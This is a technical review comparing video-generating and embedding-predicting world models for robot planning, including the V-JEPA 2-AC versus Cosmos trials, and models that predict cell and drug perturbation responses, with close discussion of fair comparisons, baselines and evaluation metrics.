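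The training loss was a poor guide to accuracy. After 1.5 million videos, the billion-weight model had a lower loss than the 70-million-weight model but got only 3.7 per cent of frames right, compared with 41 per cent for the smaller model. Guo and colleagues also extrapolated from their results to estimate the computation needed for 98 per cent accuracy. The estimate ranged from 24 PF-days to more than 400,000 depending on which results they included, so it is too unreliable to use for planning.

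A network with 2.8 million weights that predicted sticker colours without any pictures was right 99.9 per cent of the time after 20 moves. Training it took about 0.0004 PF-days, nearly 8,000 times less than training the billion-weight model. This difference overstates how much computation an embedding predictor could save, because the small network received the stickers as symbols, while an embedding predictor would first have to learn to find them in images.

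Drawing the cube was not the main difficulty either. Showing all six faces to a 270-million-weight model raised its accuracy from 35 to 93 per cent, although it had more to draw. In another test, the team trained a generator with only 20 million weights to predict the sticker colours too, and to use those predictions when generating frames. It got 67.3 per cent of frames right, about the same as an ordinary generator that had used 30 times as much computation. The method needs the true colours during training, which a simulator can supply but internet video can't. Still, the result suggests that much of the ordinary generator's computation went into learning the state of the cube through a loss that barely rewards doing so.

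### Which costs are likely to remain

Much of the delay in interactive video comes from poor engineering, and recent work has already removed a good part of that delay. The speedups help planners less than they help viewers, because a planner that scores latent codes doesn't need the decoder during its search. The search would still benefit from faster denoising passes and, in longer rollouts, faster cache updates.

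Diffusion used to multiply the computation for each frame by 50 or more, and now often multiplies it by two to four. The remaining extra computation lets the model sample different outcomes. An embedding predictor that uses flow matching to represent several futures also needs this extra computation.

The computation needed for detail itself is harder to remove, but little of it goes into producing pixels. FastFrames takes over 30 milliseconds to work out what four frames should contain and one millisecond to turn its internal features into those frames. The longer step depends on how many tokens describe the scene, so models that predict embeddings can also need a lot of computation. According to *WA-JEPA* (2026), one plan on the Push-T task takes about 1,113 trillion operations with DINO-WM and 2.7 trillion with LeWorldModel. Both predict embeddings without any denoising, but DINO-WM predicts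 one for every patch of the image, while LeWorldModel describes the whole image with 192 numbers. The resulting gap of about 400 times is far larger than the gap between four denoising steps and one.

V-JEPA 2-AC is another embedding predictor that needs a lot of computation. For each decision, its billion-weight encoder processes only the current image and the goal, but its 300-million-weight predictor runs 8,000 times on 256 patches. At two operations per weight and patch, the search takes about 1,200 trillion operations, roughly a thousand times as many as the encoder. The encoder's size therefore matters mainly in training, and most of the computation in each decision comes from predicting the detailed embedding. On one consumer GPU, Assran and colleagues needed 16 seconds per action, though an older Cosmos generator took four minutes to evaluate a tenth as many candidates.

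Compact embeddings make planning much faster. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) completes a whole search in 10 to 17 milliseconds on simple simulated tasks, less time than FastFrames needs for one forecast. But a compact embedding can leave out information the task requires. LeWorldModel's 192-number embedding contains little information about the gripper's orientation, so a planner could search thousands of its forecasts quickly and still not find the right angle for a grasp.

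## Which kind of model leads to better decisions?

A fast search is useful only if the plan it finds works outside the model. The most direct test is to let a robot act on each model's forecasts and count how often it succeeds. Few experiments have compared a generator and an embedding predictor this way, and the best-known one is in the V-JEPA 2 paper.

### A robot arm in two laboratories

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that don't appear in its training data. The planner received a picture of the goal and the view from one low-resolution camera. It planned only one action ahead and replanned after each movement. They ran each task ten times in each laboratory, varying the starting positions of the arm and the objects.

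The team compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo, a policy that imitates recorded robot movements without planning. Octo had already trained on more than a million recordings, and the team trained it further on Droid, the same collection that supplied V-JEPA 2-AC's 62 hours of training data. In the second laboratory, they also planned with an early version of Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator. The table shows the percentage of successful trials.

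| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 | 60 | 0 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Carry a cup | 15 | 75 | 60 | – |
| Carry a box | 70 | 75 | 70 | – |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Pick up and place a box | 10 | 65 | 50 | 0 |

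The robot easily moved its empty gripper to a position with all three, but the results differed when it had to handle an object. It never managed to pick something up and place it with Cosmos, but did so in 13 of 20 trials with V-JEPA 2-AC.

With only ten trials per model, the smaller differences mean little. If the two failures at reaching had fallen at random among the twenty trials, both would have come from the same model 47 per cent of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the eight successes at placing the cup, which would all have come from the same model less than once in a thousand times. V-JEPA 2-AC's own results are also a little odd, because in the second laboratory the robot picked up and placed the cup in 8 of 10 trials but grasped it in only 6 of 10 when grasping was the whole task.

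Picking up and placing an object takes up to 18 actions. Planning all 18 takes about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC, at 16 seconds per action, and 72 minutes with Cosmos, at four minutes per action.

### How fair was the comparison with Cosmos?

In each of ten refinement rounds, the planner tried 800 candidate actions with V-JEPA 2-AC but only 80 with Cosmos. Trying 800 with Cosmos would have taken about 40 minutes per action, and a 16-second limit would have allowed only about five candidates per round. The comparison therefore favored Cosmos as a way to choose between the two systems as they stood in 2025, but it was unfair to Cosmos as a test of which model forecasts better. Running V-JEPA 2-AC with 80 candidates would have taken about two seconds per action and shown how much of its lead came from the larger search.

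Assran and colleagues tried hard to adapt Cosmos. They took a version with seven billion weights, already trained on 20 million hours of video, and trained it further on Droid with NVIDIA's code. The model made poor use of the current frame at first, so they raised the noise level in training by a factor of about seven. They also lowered the learning rate and removed a setting that randomly hid parts of the input. Still, they knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos and had much more experience with their own model, so NVIDIA might have got better results from Cosmos.

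The planner also measured distance to the goal differently for the two models, using codes for Cosmos and embeddings for V-JEPA 2-AC. A code has to preserve the grain of the table and the shadows, so a small error in either could affect the distance more than the position of the cup does. Cosmos may have predicted the right movement and still received a bad score. To check, one could decode its predictions, embed the resulting images with V-JEPA 2's encoder and measure their distance to the goal's embedding.

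The goal pictures made the task easier for both models. To pick up and place an object, the robot received three in turn, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, and finally in place. The planner worked towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. Looking one action ahead was enough because someone had already divided the task into stages. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about planning over long periods.

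Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions and kept the one that worked best. If they judged the positions mainly by V-JEPA 2-AC's performance, this choice favoured that model. The model has to infer from the picture which direction is forwards, and its estimate rotated almost in proportion to the camera's movement around the table. A robot could correct this by making random movements and comparing them with the ones the model infers, but the team didn't do so in the experiments.

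A mistake in the code behind V-JEPA 2-AC's published results probably also handicapped the model. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) identified the mistake in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* One part of the loss was supposed to teach the model to predict two steps ahead, but it compared the second prediction with the frame after the first step. Retrained without the mistake, the model chose much better actions on recorded videos of a robot arm.

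None of this makes it likely that Cosmos was the better model for grasping cups in 2025, but the experiment can't separate the effect of predicting embeddings from the effects of a larger search and a better measure of distance. The four-minute figure is probably the most outdated, since newer generators need far fewer denoising steps.

### A second comparison, with wheeled robots

*Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and Shen, 2026) compared models on recordings from robots driving through parks, campuses and residential areas. Given a starting picture and a goal picture, each model had to pick which of 64 possible routes ended closest to the goal. NWM, a video generator with a billion weights, generated the view at the end of each route, and the planner compared it with the goal picture by LPIPS. DINO-WM, with 49 million weights,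 predicted embeddings, which were compared with the embedding of the goal picture.

DINO-WM's choices ended 18 to 28 per cent closer to the goal than NWM's on the three datasets. In another test, the models had to pick the robot's actual route out of three, so guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. NWM was right 41 or 42 per cent of the time on every dataset, while DINO-WM scored 84, 42 and 55 per cent. With five routes on the second dataset, NWM was slightly ahead. As with Cosmos, NWM's poor results could come from the measure of distance as much as from the forecasts. Two pictures of the same lawn taken several metres apart may look more alike than two pictures taken from the same place in different light.

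Wang and colleagues' own model did better than both. It predicts latents and then a score for how close each route comes to the goal. During training, the researchers take routes from other recordings, apply them to the current picture, and use simple geometry to calculate how far from the goal each would end. On one dataset, a version trained with only the recorded route picked the right route out of three in 34 per cent of cases, which is no better than guessing. Adding one alternative route raised this to 62 per cent, and adding 15 raised it to 70, with no change to the model's design. This gain was larger than the difference between NWM and DINO-WM on the same data. But the geometry ignores obstacles, so a route through a wall can get a good score in training.

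### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To compare predicting codes with predicting embeddings, researchers should train both models on the same videos and robot recordings, with predictors of the same size. The planner should score both models' predictions with the same distance measure, or with a small network that estimates the object's position from either kind of latent. Researchers should report results for equal numbers of candidate plans and again for equal computing time, because the answers may differ. They should also choose the camera setup and goal pictures before testing either model, and spend equal effort tuning each.

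Comparisons should also include more trials. Detecting a difference between success rates of 50 and 70 per cent with reasonable reliability takes roughly 90 trials per model. That is a lot of work with a real robot arm, but it is feasible if each decision takes seconds.

### What makes planning with embeddings work

Most other comparisons are between embedding predictors. Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on four simulated tasks, where each goal was an image from 25 time steps later in the same recording. A complete search took less than a second, up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, because LeWorldModel's embedding is compact. On Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded more often than DINO-WM, even when DINO-WM also received a measurement of the agent's position.

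In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) later trained LeWorldModel themselves on the same four tasks and a new one with bouncing balls. The table shows the success rates in per cent. The third column is for a version that also learned to predict the important objects' positions and sizes, which the simulator supplied during training. The last column gives the ranking that Maes and colleagues found.

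| Task | LeWorldModel | With object positions | LeWorldModel's rank in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 91.2 | 95.2 | Ahead of DINO-WM and PLDM |
| Steering a two-jointed arm | 84.8 | 89.6 | Ahead of DINO-WM and PLDM |
| Moving a cube | 66.4 | 70.0 | Slightly behind DINO-WM |
| Moving between two rooms | 84.0 | 86.0 | Behind DINO-WM and PLDM |
| Two balls, four steps | 1.1 | 92.4 | – |

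Whether LeWorldModel or DINO-WM does better on the cube task depends on the amount of computation used for planning. When Maes and colleagues gave both models the same amount, LeWorldModel did much better. In the two-room task, LeWorldModel succeeds less often than PLDM, although its embedding records the agent's position just as accurately. The difference must have another cause, such as worse forecasts or a less useful distance between embeddings.

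In the most instructive task, one ball moves by itself and bounces off the walls while the planner steers a second ball to a target. LeWorldModel's embedding tracked the first ball, but distances between embeddings barely reflected the second, so the planner couldn't use them to measure whether its ball was getting closer. The protection against collapse had still worked, since the embeddings varied from picture to picture. Training on object positions fixed the problem, though the embedding then recorded the self-moving ball slightly less well. A generator would at least have been penalized in training for leaving out either ball, since both were visible, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test one.

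Each of the gains on the four older tasks is small enough to be due to chance. In two of these tasks, moving the cube and steering the arm, distances between embeddings were almost uncorrelated with distances between objects, but the planner usually succeeded. A low correlation is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't reliably predict whether the planner will succeed.

Terver and colleagues made the most systematic study of design choices. They started from DINO-WM and changed one thing at a time. Their recommendations differ between simulated tasks and real recordings of a robot arm:

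| Design choice | Simulated tasks | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen image encoder | DINOv2, small | DINOv3, large |
| Layers in the predictor | 6 | 12 |
| Steps predicted in a row during training | 2 | 6 |
| Frames the predictor can use | 3 | 5 |

The predictor needs at least two frames to estimate how fast something is moving, and models that could use only one did much worse. Using too many frames also hurt performance, partly because fewer recordings are long enough. Larger models didn't help in the simulated tasks, but they did on the real recordings, where the scenes are more complicated.

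DINO encoders led to better plans than V-JEPA encoders, even though V-JEPA was trained on video. Terver and colleagues suggest that DINO separates objects more sharply, so a moving object changes only a few parts of the embedding. Measurements from the robot's joints also helped. Without them, the simulated arm often got close to its goal and then moved back and forth, because the last small distance hardly changed the embedding.

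The cross-entropy method was the best search method overall, but methods that follow the slope of the distance to the goal in the embedding did better in a simple simulated arm task, where each step towards the goal also reduces that distance. They did badly in mazes, where the agent first has to move away from the goal to get around a wall.

The model that combined the best choices succeeded in 79 per cent of trials in a simulated room with a wall, compared with 64 per cent for DINO-WM, and in 70 per cent on Push-T, compared with 66. On real recordings, it scored 48 for how closely its planned actions matched the real ones, compared with 39 for DINO-WM and 43 for the corrected V-JEPA 2-AC. The same models did poorly in a kitchen simulator they hadn't trained on, where none placed objects successfully in more than a third of trials. DINO-WM's 66 per cent on Push-T and LeWorldModel's 91 per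 cent in the other study come from different set-ups, so they don't show which model is better.

### What generators have achieved

The best evidence for generators comes from two other uses, testing a policy and training one. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics team at Google DeepMind (2025) adapted the video generator Veo to take robot actions as input and show several camera views at once. They ran eight versions of a robot policy in it on five tasks for a two-armed robot, and checked the results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulated results predicted which versions would do better and which changes to a scene, such as a new background or an unfamiliar object, would hurt performance most.

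Ranking policies is easier than predicting their success rates. If the simulator halved every policy's success rate, turning 80 per cent into 40 and 60 into 30, the ranking would still be perfect. A correct ranking is enough for a developer who wants to pick the best of eight versions, but not for one who has to decide whether a robot is safe to sell. Slow generation matters less for evaluating policies than for planning, because a hundred simulated trials need a hundred long rollouts, while V-JEPA 2-AC's planner evaluates 8,000 short ones for every action.

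Dreamer 4 collected diamonds in Minecraft, which shows that a generative model can also train a policy. The agent that practised inside the model did better than one that had only imitated recorded players, so the model's predictions contained useful information that imitation had missed. While practising, the agent works from the network's internal representation of the game and doesn't need rendered images. The result therefore supports learning to predict latent codes more than generating pixels.

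DIAMOND, a 2024 model that Alonso, Jelley and colleagues describe in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, gives the clearest example of small details affecting decisions. It generates the frames of Atari games directly as pixels, with three denoising steps per frame, and an agent learns to play inside it. Each agent could collect only about two hours of real play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, the agents averaged 1.46 over 26 games, compared with 1.05 for agents trained in IRIS, an earlier model that compresses each frame into a few discrete codes.

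IRIS sometimes turned an enemy into a reward for one frame. Only a few pixels change, so a viewer might not notice, but the agent should approach rewards and avoid enemies. DIAMOND mostly kept such details consistent, and its advantage over IRIS was especially large in games where they matter. Both models generate frames, so the comparison shows that losing details can lead to worse decisions, but it doesn't test whether predicting embeddings does. MuZero plays Atari games well without generating any frames, because training on reward favors representations that distinguish enemies from rewards.

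### How a search finds a model's mistakes

A simple calculation shows how strongly a search favours plans that the model overestimates. Suppose that plan $a$ would really leave the cup at a distance $d(a)$ from its mark, while the model predicts

$$\hat{d}(a) = d(a) + e(a)$$

with an error $e(a)$ that averages zero and has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If all plans are equally good and their errors are independent, the best of 80 plans will look about $2.4\sigma$ better than it is, and the best of 800 about $3.2\sigma$ better. A larger search therefore finds better plans but also larger errors.

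The effect is worse when the model is less accurate in some situations than in others. Suppose there are 800 plans that would all leave the cup 10 centimetres from the mark, and $\sigma$ is 0.5 centimetres for the 400 that involve familiar situations and 2 centimetres for the 400 that involve unfamiliar ones. The best familiar plan will appear to end about 8.5 centimetres away, and the best unfamiliar one about 4. The planner will almost always pick an unfamiliar plan, even though it has no advantage. Refinement then makes the effect worse, because the next round draws more plans from the same region.

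A policy trained inside a model can exploit errors even more thoroughly, since it may practise for millions of steps before acting in the real environment. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller, for example, did far better in the model of the shooting game than in the real one. In the model, it learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing, and in some rollouts it could make a fireball disappear as it formed. The controller also received the internal activity of the memory network, which may have made such tricks easier to find.

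Making the model more random helped because a trick that depended on a specific wrong forecast no longer worked reliably. But too much randomness made the imagined game too hard to learn from, and survival in the real game fell from 1,092 steps at the best setting to 753. Randomness also doesn't help if the model is wrong in the same way every time.

Another option is to penalise plans about which the model is uncertain:

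$$\min_a \; \hat{d}(a) + \kappa\, u(a)$$

Here $u(a)$ estimates the model's typical error for plan $a$, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with 800 plans, $\kappa = 3$ would add a penalty of 1.5 centimetres to the familiar plans and 6 centimetres to the unfamiliar ones, which would remove the false advantage almost exactly. In practice, $u$ could be the disagreement between several models or between several samples from one model. But models trained on the same biased recordings may make the same wrong prediction, and the penalty would then be too small.

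Designers can also keep the search close to the training data. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in the recordings. Dreamer 4's training penalises the agent for departing too far from the behaviour it learned by imitation, and Wang and colleagues use a similar penalty when they train a driving policy inside their model. But a robot held close to old behaviour can't discover much better behaviour.

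Short rollouts give errors less time to grow, and frequent new pictures correct them. In one test, V-JEPA 2-AC's forecasts favoured a movement of about 5 centimetres when the correct one was 10. That error would ruin a long plan carried out without new pictures. A robot that looks again after every movement just takes more steps, and in the reaching tasks it always got within 4 centimetres of its goal. But looking again doesn't help after a mistake that can't be undone, such as tipping the cup.

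A world model has to be tested on the decisions it leads to as well as on its forecasts. Terver and colleagues corrected a fault in V-JEPA 2-AC. Pictures decoded from the faulty model's rollouts looked very similar to those from the corrected version, and the faulty model even seemed to pass a test in which a cup should rise only if the gripper is closed. But its plans were much worse. An engineer who had only watched the rollouts would probably have approved the faulty model.

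### Which tasks favour which model

The evidence currently favors embedding predictors for short manipulation tasks with a goal picture. The robot has to compare many small movements quickly, and V-JEPA 2-AC did this better than Cosmos, even if part of its lead came from the conditions of the test. Before relying on such a model, engineers should check that its embedding contains the information the task depends on, because the two-ball experiment shows that an embedding can miss it completely.

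Tasks that depend on fine detail don't clearly favour either kind. Training somewhat rewards a generator for keeping every visible detail, but its tokenizer may lose a small one, as happened with IRIS. An embedding predictor can use an encoder that preserves positions well, or receive exact measurements from the robot's joints. If designers know in advance which detail matters, training the model to predict it directly is probably the safest choice with either kind.

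The evidence fits the theory least well on long tasks. LeCun expects abstract predictions to reach further into the future, but V-JEPA 2-AC planned only one action ahead, and Maes and colleagues list short planning horizons as a limitation of LeWorldModel. The most impressive result on a long task so far is Dreamer 4's search for diamonds. Its agent learns to estimate how much reward will follow a situation, so it doesn't have to roll the model out for the whole search. A model that predicts embeddings could support the same method. Dreamer 4's success is therefore clearer evidence that a trained policy helps with long tasks than that generating frames does.

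Developers need a generator or a conventional simulator to test a policy that takes camera images as input, or to let people inspect what the policy does in a dangerous scene. The Veo results are good evidence that a generator can rank such policies before anyone tries them on a robot. The final choice still requires real trials, particularly if one of the policies was trained in the same generator and may have learned the generator's mistakes.

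## Predicting the effects of interventions in cells and patients

A developer who doubts a simulated robot trial can repeat it on a real robot. Biologists can check predictions about cells in much the same way, although a large drug screen is slow and expensive. Doctors can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, so a model that reliably predicted the effects of treatments would be very valuable to them. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Towards World Models in Biomedical Research*, propose building world models at every scale from molecules to patients. The usual parts have these counterparts:

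| | Cell | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything in the cell that affects its response | The disease and the condition of the rest of the body |
| Observation | Activity of thousands of genes, or a microscope image | Scans, laboratory results and medical records |
| Action | A perturbation, such as adding a drug or switching off a gene | A treatment, with its dose and timing |

Biologists measure a gene's activity, or expression, by counting the RNA copies a cell has made of it. Most models of cells predict a single step, from untreated cells to treated ones, while a model of a patient may have to predict many steps in sequence over months of treatment.

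### Why mistakes are hard to see

Hardly anyone can look at the predicted activity of 20,000 genes and tell that no drug would produce it, whereas anyone can see that a ball shouldn't stop in mid-air. Generated medical images can mislead even experts. *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis* (Khosravi, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that turns an X-ray from before a hip replacement into one from afterwards. Surgeons rated its images as more anatomically accurate than real ones. The model had learned to show successful operations, so its images may be too optimistic as forecasts for a particular patient.

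Measuring the gene activity of a single cell destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after adding a drug. Instead, they compare a group of treated cells with a group of untreated ones. Suppose a gene's activity is 1 in half the cells and 3 in the other half, in both groups. The drug may have done nothing, or it may have switched every cell from one level to the other, and researchers can't tell which from the data. Patients can be measured repeatedly, but Vallée (2026) points out in *Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support* that each patient still has only one history under one sequence of treatments.

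The governing laws are also mostly unknown. A program can check the path of a thrown ball against a formula, but no formula gives the activity of thousands of genes after a new drug. *Toward trustworthy virtual cells* (Li, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have written explicit equations for some well-understood processes in cells. These models take a lot of work to build and are hard to transfer between cell types.

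Researchers therefore have to find errors by comparing predictions with experiments, and the choice of score matters a great deal. A common score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity across all genes. Most perturbations change only a small share of the genes, so a model can get a high correlation by copying the untreated cells. Suppose that activity in untreated cells, $x$, has a standard deviation of 1 across genes, and that the change, $d$, has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is unrelated to $x$. The table of possible scores then starts very high:

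$$\text{corr}(x,\; x+d) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.1^2}} \approx 0.995, \qquad \text{corr}(x-d,\; x+d) = \frac{1-0.1^2}{1+0.1^2} \approx 0.980$$

The first value is for a model that predicts no change at all. The second is for a model that gets every change backwards.

Gao (2026), in *The Delta Gap*, found a real case of this with GEARS, a neural network that uses known relationships between genes. On 509 perturbations absent from its training data, its predictions had a correlation of 0.977 with the measured activity but only 0.076 with the measured change. Predicting the same average change for every perturbation gave a higher correlation with the measured change, 0.267. When Gao trained GEARS to match the changes directly, its correlation rose to 0.179, still below 0.267.

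### Simple baselines and deep networks

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) is the best-known test of such models. It compares two deep networks and five foundation models (large networks pretrained on data from many cells) against deliberately simple methods.

In one experiment, the models had to predict what happens when researchers raise the activity of two genes at once. The data cover 100 single genes and 124 pairs in K562, a line of leukaemia cells. (Gao lists the cells in this dataset as A549, a lung cancer line, and reports good results on it as transfer from K562. If Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues are right, both sets of cells came from the same line.) The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs. The additive baseline used only the single genes:

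$$\hat{y}^{A+B} = y^A + y^B - y^{\varnothing}$$

Here $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the average activities after raising gene A or gene B, and $y^{\varnothing}$ is the activity in untreated cells. If raising A increases a third gene's activity by 2 units and raising B increases it by 1, the baseline predicts an increase of 3 when both are raised. Every deep model had a larger error than this baseline.

The additive baseline can't predict interactions, in which two interventions together have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones. No deep network found them better than a model that always predicts no change, though deep networks ought to have an advantage here. The no-change model can find some interactions because the two effects often partly overlap. If the separate effects add up to a rise of 3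 but the true rise is 1.5, a prediction of 0 at least departs from the sum in the right direction.

A harder task is to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that nobody perturbed in the training data. The linear baseline for this task is

$$\hat{Y} = G\,W P^\top + b$$

where $G$ describes each measured gene with a few numbers, $P$ does the same for each perturbed gene, $W$ connects the two, and $b$ is the average activity over the training perturbations. No deep model consistently beat this baseline, or even $b$ alone. The method that did consistently best was a linear model whose $P$ came from perturbation experiments on a different type of cell. Pretraining on large collections of unperturbed cells helped only slightly. This fits the view of Li and colleagues that a model can't learn what interventions do from observed cells alone.

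In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) of Pfizer also report that a simple baseline beat the best deep networks. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as three established deep models across ten datasets. One explanation is that the baselines are close to correct. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) suggests that the effects of many gene pairs are nearly additive.

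The main reply is that the scores were unfair. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that the many genes that don't respond outweigh the few that do in the score, which pushes models towards predicting the average. Suppose a perturbation changes 50 of 5,000 genes by 1 unit each. A model that predicts half of each change and is wrong by 0.1 on every other gene has a total squared error of $50 \times 0.25 + 4{,}950 \times 0.01 = 62$. Predicting no change has an error of 50. If the score counted only the 50 genes that respond, the model's error would be 12.5, while the error from predicting no change would still be 50.

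Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, tested 13 scores on 14 datasets and kept those that clearly separate good reference predictions from uninformative ones. The deep models beat the mean, no-change and linear baselines on these scores, and sometimes the additive baseline too. This is good evidence against the claim that deep models have learned nothing. However, a score that emphasises responding genes penalises false alarms less, and these would matter to a drug developer looking for side effects.

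Correlating the changes instead of the activities can still inflate the score, because perturbed cells may share changes that have little to do with the particular gene. Workshop slides from EMBL (2025), the laboratory where Huber works, present a remedy from *Systema* that measures each change from the average perturbed cell instead of the untreated one. With this baseline, a model gets no credit for predicting the average.

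Results from 2026 are still mixed. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) tests how well models trained on three cell types predict changes in a fourth. Averaging the effects of the same perturbation in the training cells worked best. A linear model scored 0.515 and the best deep network scored 0.460. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar outcome on four datasets, and *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?* (2026) found that success within one dataset may not transfer to another. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out". Baselines are improving, though. *OCCAM* (2026) compares its predictions both with known effects in other cells and with a repeat of the experiment, much as Physics-IQ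 compares generated videos with a second recording.

### PerturbBridge

On the generative side, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PerturbBridge*, predict microscope images of treated cells. Most image generators start from pure noise, but PerturbBridge starts from a picture of an untreated cell, $x_1$, and ends at a picture of a treated one, $x_0$. During training, the computer mixes the two and adds noise $n$:

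$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1 + 2\gamma\sqrt{t(1-t)}\;n$$

The network receives the mixture, the time $t$ and the perturbation, and predicts $x_0$. To generate an image, the model starts at $t = 1$ and moves to $t = 0$ in 20 steps. The two training pictures show different cells from the same batch, so the result is a plausible treated cell rather than a forecast for the cell in the starting picture.

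Squared error on pixels gives little weight to faint drug effects. Yang and colleagues therefore also train their image generator, PerturbBridge, on errors in an embedding, using two losses calculated by passing the predicted image through a frozen vision network. The first penalizes differences in mean and variance between the features of predicted images and those of real cells given the same treatment. The second pulls each predicted image towards real cells treated with drugs that work in the same way, and away from other real cells.

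The team tested it with a classifier that recognises how a drug works from a picture of a treated cell. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in per cent. CellFlux, the strongest earlier model on new drugs, uses flow matching to turn pictures of untreated cells into pictures of treated ones.

| Images | Familiar drugs | New drugs |
|---|---|---|
| PhenDiff | 52.6 | 9.6 |
| IMPA | 63.7 | 16.0 |
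| CellFlux | 64.9 | 43.2 |
| PerturbBridge without the added losses | 67.7 | 50.7 |
| PerturbBridge | 72.4 | 59.0 |
| Real treated cells | 73.6 | 88.0 |

With familiar drugs, PerturbBridge seems almost as good as real images overall but does much worse on the rarer drug mechanisms. A score that gives every mechanism equal weight was 46.9 for PerturbBridge and 69.7 for real images. With new drugs, PerturbBridge is 29 points behind real images. About half of its lead over CellFlux on these drugs came from the new way of generating images and half from the added losses. Similar losses raised CellFlux's result by only 1.5 points.

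The added losses train PerturbBridge on something close to what the classifier tests, but it also beat CellFlux when the team judged the images with two other sets of features. The study lacks a simple baseline of the kind that has matched or beaten the gene models. Such a baseline could return a real image of a cell treated with the most similar known drug.

Yang and colleagues also prove that FID, a standard measure of image quality, can give a better score to a model that is always wrong about the biology than to one that is right. FID compares the means and covariances of features in real and generated images. Suppose two drugs are equally common, and one raises a feature by $\delta$ while the other lowers it by $\delta$. A model that swaps the two effects still produces the right overall collection of images, so its FID is a perfect 0. A model that gets both effects right but shifts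 an irrelevant background feature by $a$ has an FID of $a^2$. Calculating FID separately for each drug raises the swapped model's score to $4\delta^2$, which is still better than $a^2$ if $a$ is more than $2\delta$.

### PerturbJEPA and JEPA-Anything

Pang, He and colleagues (2026), in *PerturbJEPA*, predict embeddings of gene activity and never reconstruct it. Their model takes a group of untreated cells, a drug and a dose, and outputs a group of embeddings. Since the treated cells are different individuals, training compares whole groups:

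$$\mathcal{D}(U,V) = \overline{|u-v|} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{|u-u'|} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{|v-v'|}$$

Each bar denotes an average over all pairs, with $u$ and $u'$ from the predicted group and $v$ and $v'$ from the real one. If half of the predicted cells are at −1 and half at +1, while all the real cells are at 0, the two groups have the same mean, but $\mathcal{D}$ is $1 - 0.5 - 0 = 0.5$. The loss can therefore distinguish a group in which some cells respond strongly from one in which all respond a little.

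The model has a problem much like that of the JEPA that encoded the carpet and ignored the cup. Cells from different lines differ far more than treated and untreated cells from the same line. An encoder can keep the differences between lines, drop the effect of the drug, and still get a low loss. Pang and colleagues call this interventional contrast collapse, and they show why the usual protection doesn't prevent it. Suppose that $H$ depends on the cell line and $R$ on the treatment, and the latent is

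$$z = \sqrt{1-s^2}\,H + s\,R$$

If $H$ and $R$ are independent standard normal variables, $z$ is also standard normal for any $s$. SIGReg only checks that embeddings have this distribution, so they pass even when $s = 0$ and they no longer contain any information about the treatment. The prediction error also shrinks as $s$ shrinks.

The remedy is to compare the average treated cell with the average untreated cell, which is the only comparison the data allow. A small network turns the difference in average gene activity into a vector, and the difference between the average embeddings has to match that vector after scaling. Applying SIGReg to these vectors keeps them from all shrinking to zero. Two other losses train the model to rank the right drug above similar drugs and the right dose above the other doses.

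In the test, the model receives treated and untreated cells and has to identify the treatment. It predicts the results of more than 700 combinations of drug and dose and picks the combination whose predicted result is closest to the real treated cells. The table shows the percentage of 3,592 cases in which it found the exact drug and dose. STATE is a strong earlier model that predicts gene activity.

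| Model | Correct drug and dose |
|---|---|
| Average effect | 4.5 |
| Linear model | 75.6 |
| PerturbJEPA without ranking losses | 82.5 |
| STATE | 88.1 |
| PerturbJEPA | 91.5 |

Both deep models clearly beat the linear one, which is good evidence that deep networks can help when the training data contain many perturbations. The comparison between embeddings and gene activity is less clear. PerturbJEPA beat STATE only after training on a ranking task very similar to the test, and did worse without it. With only the drug-ranking loss in place, protecting treatment effects raised PerturbJEPA's result from 1.0 to 87.5 per cent. The information kept in the embedding therefore mattered far more than the difference between PerturbJEPA and STATE.

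Every drug and cell line in the test also appeared in training, but in different combinations. Pang and colleagues trained each version only once, so their confidence interval for the lead over STATE, 1.7 to 5.1 points, does not account for variation between training runs.

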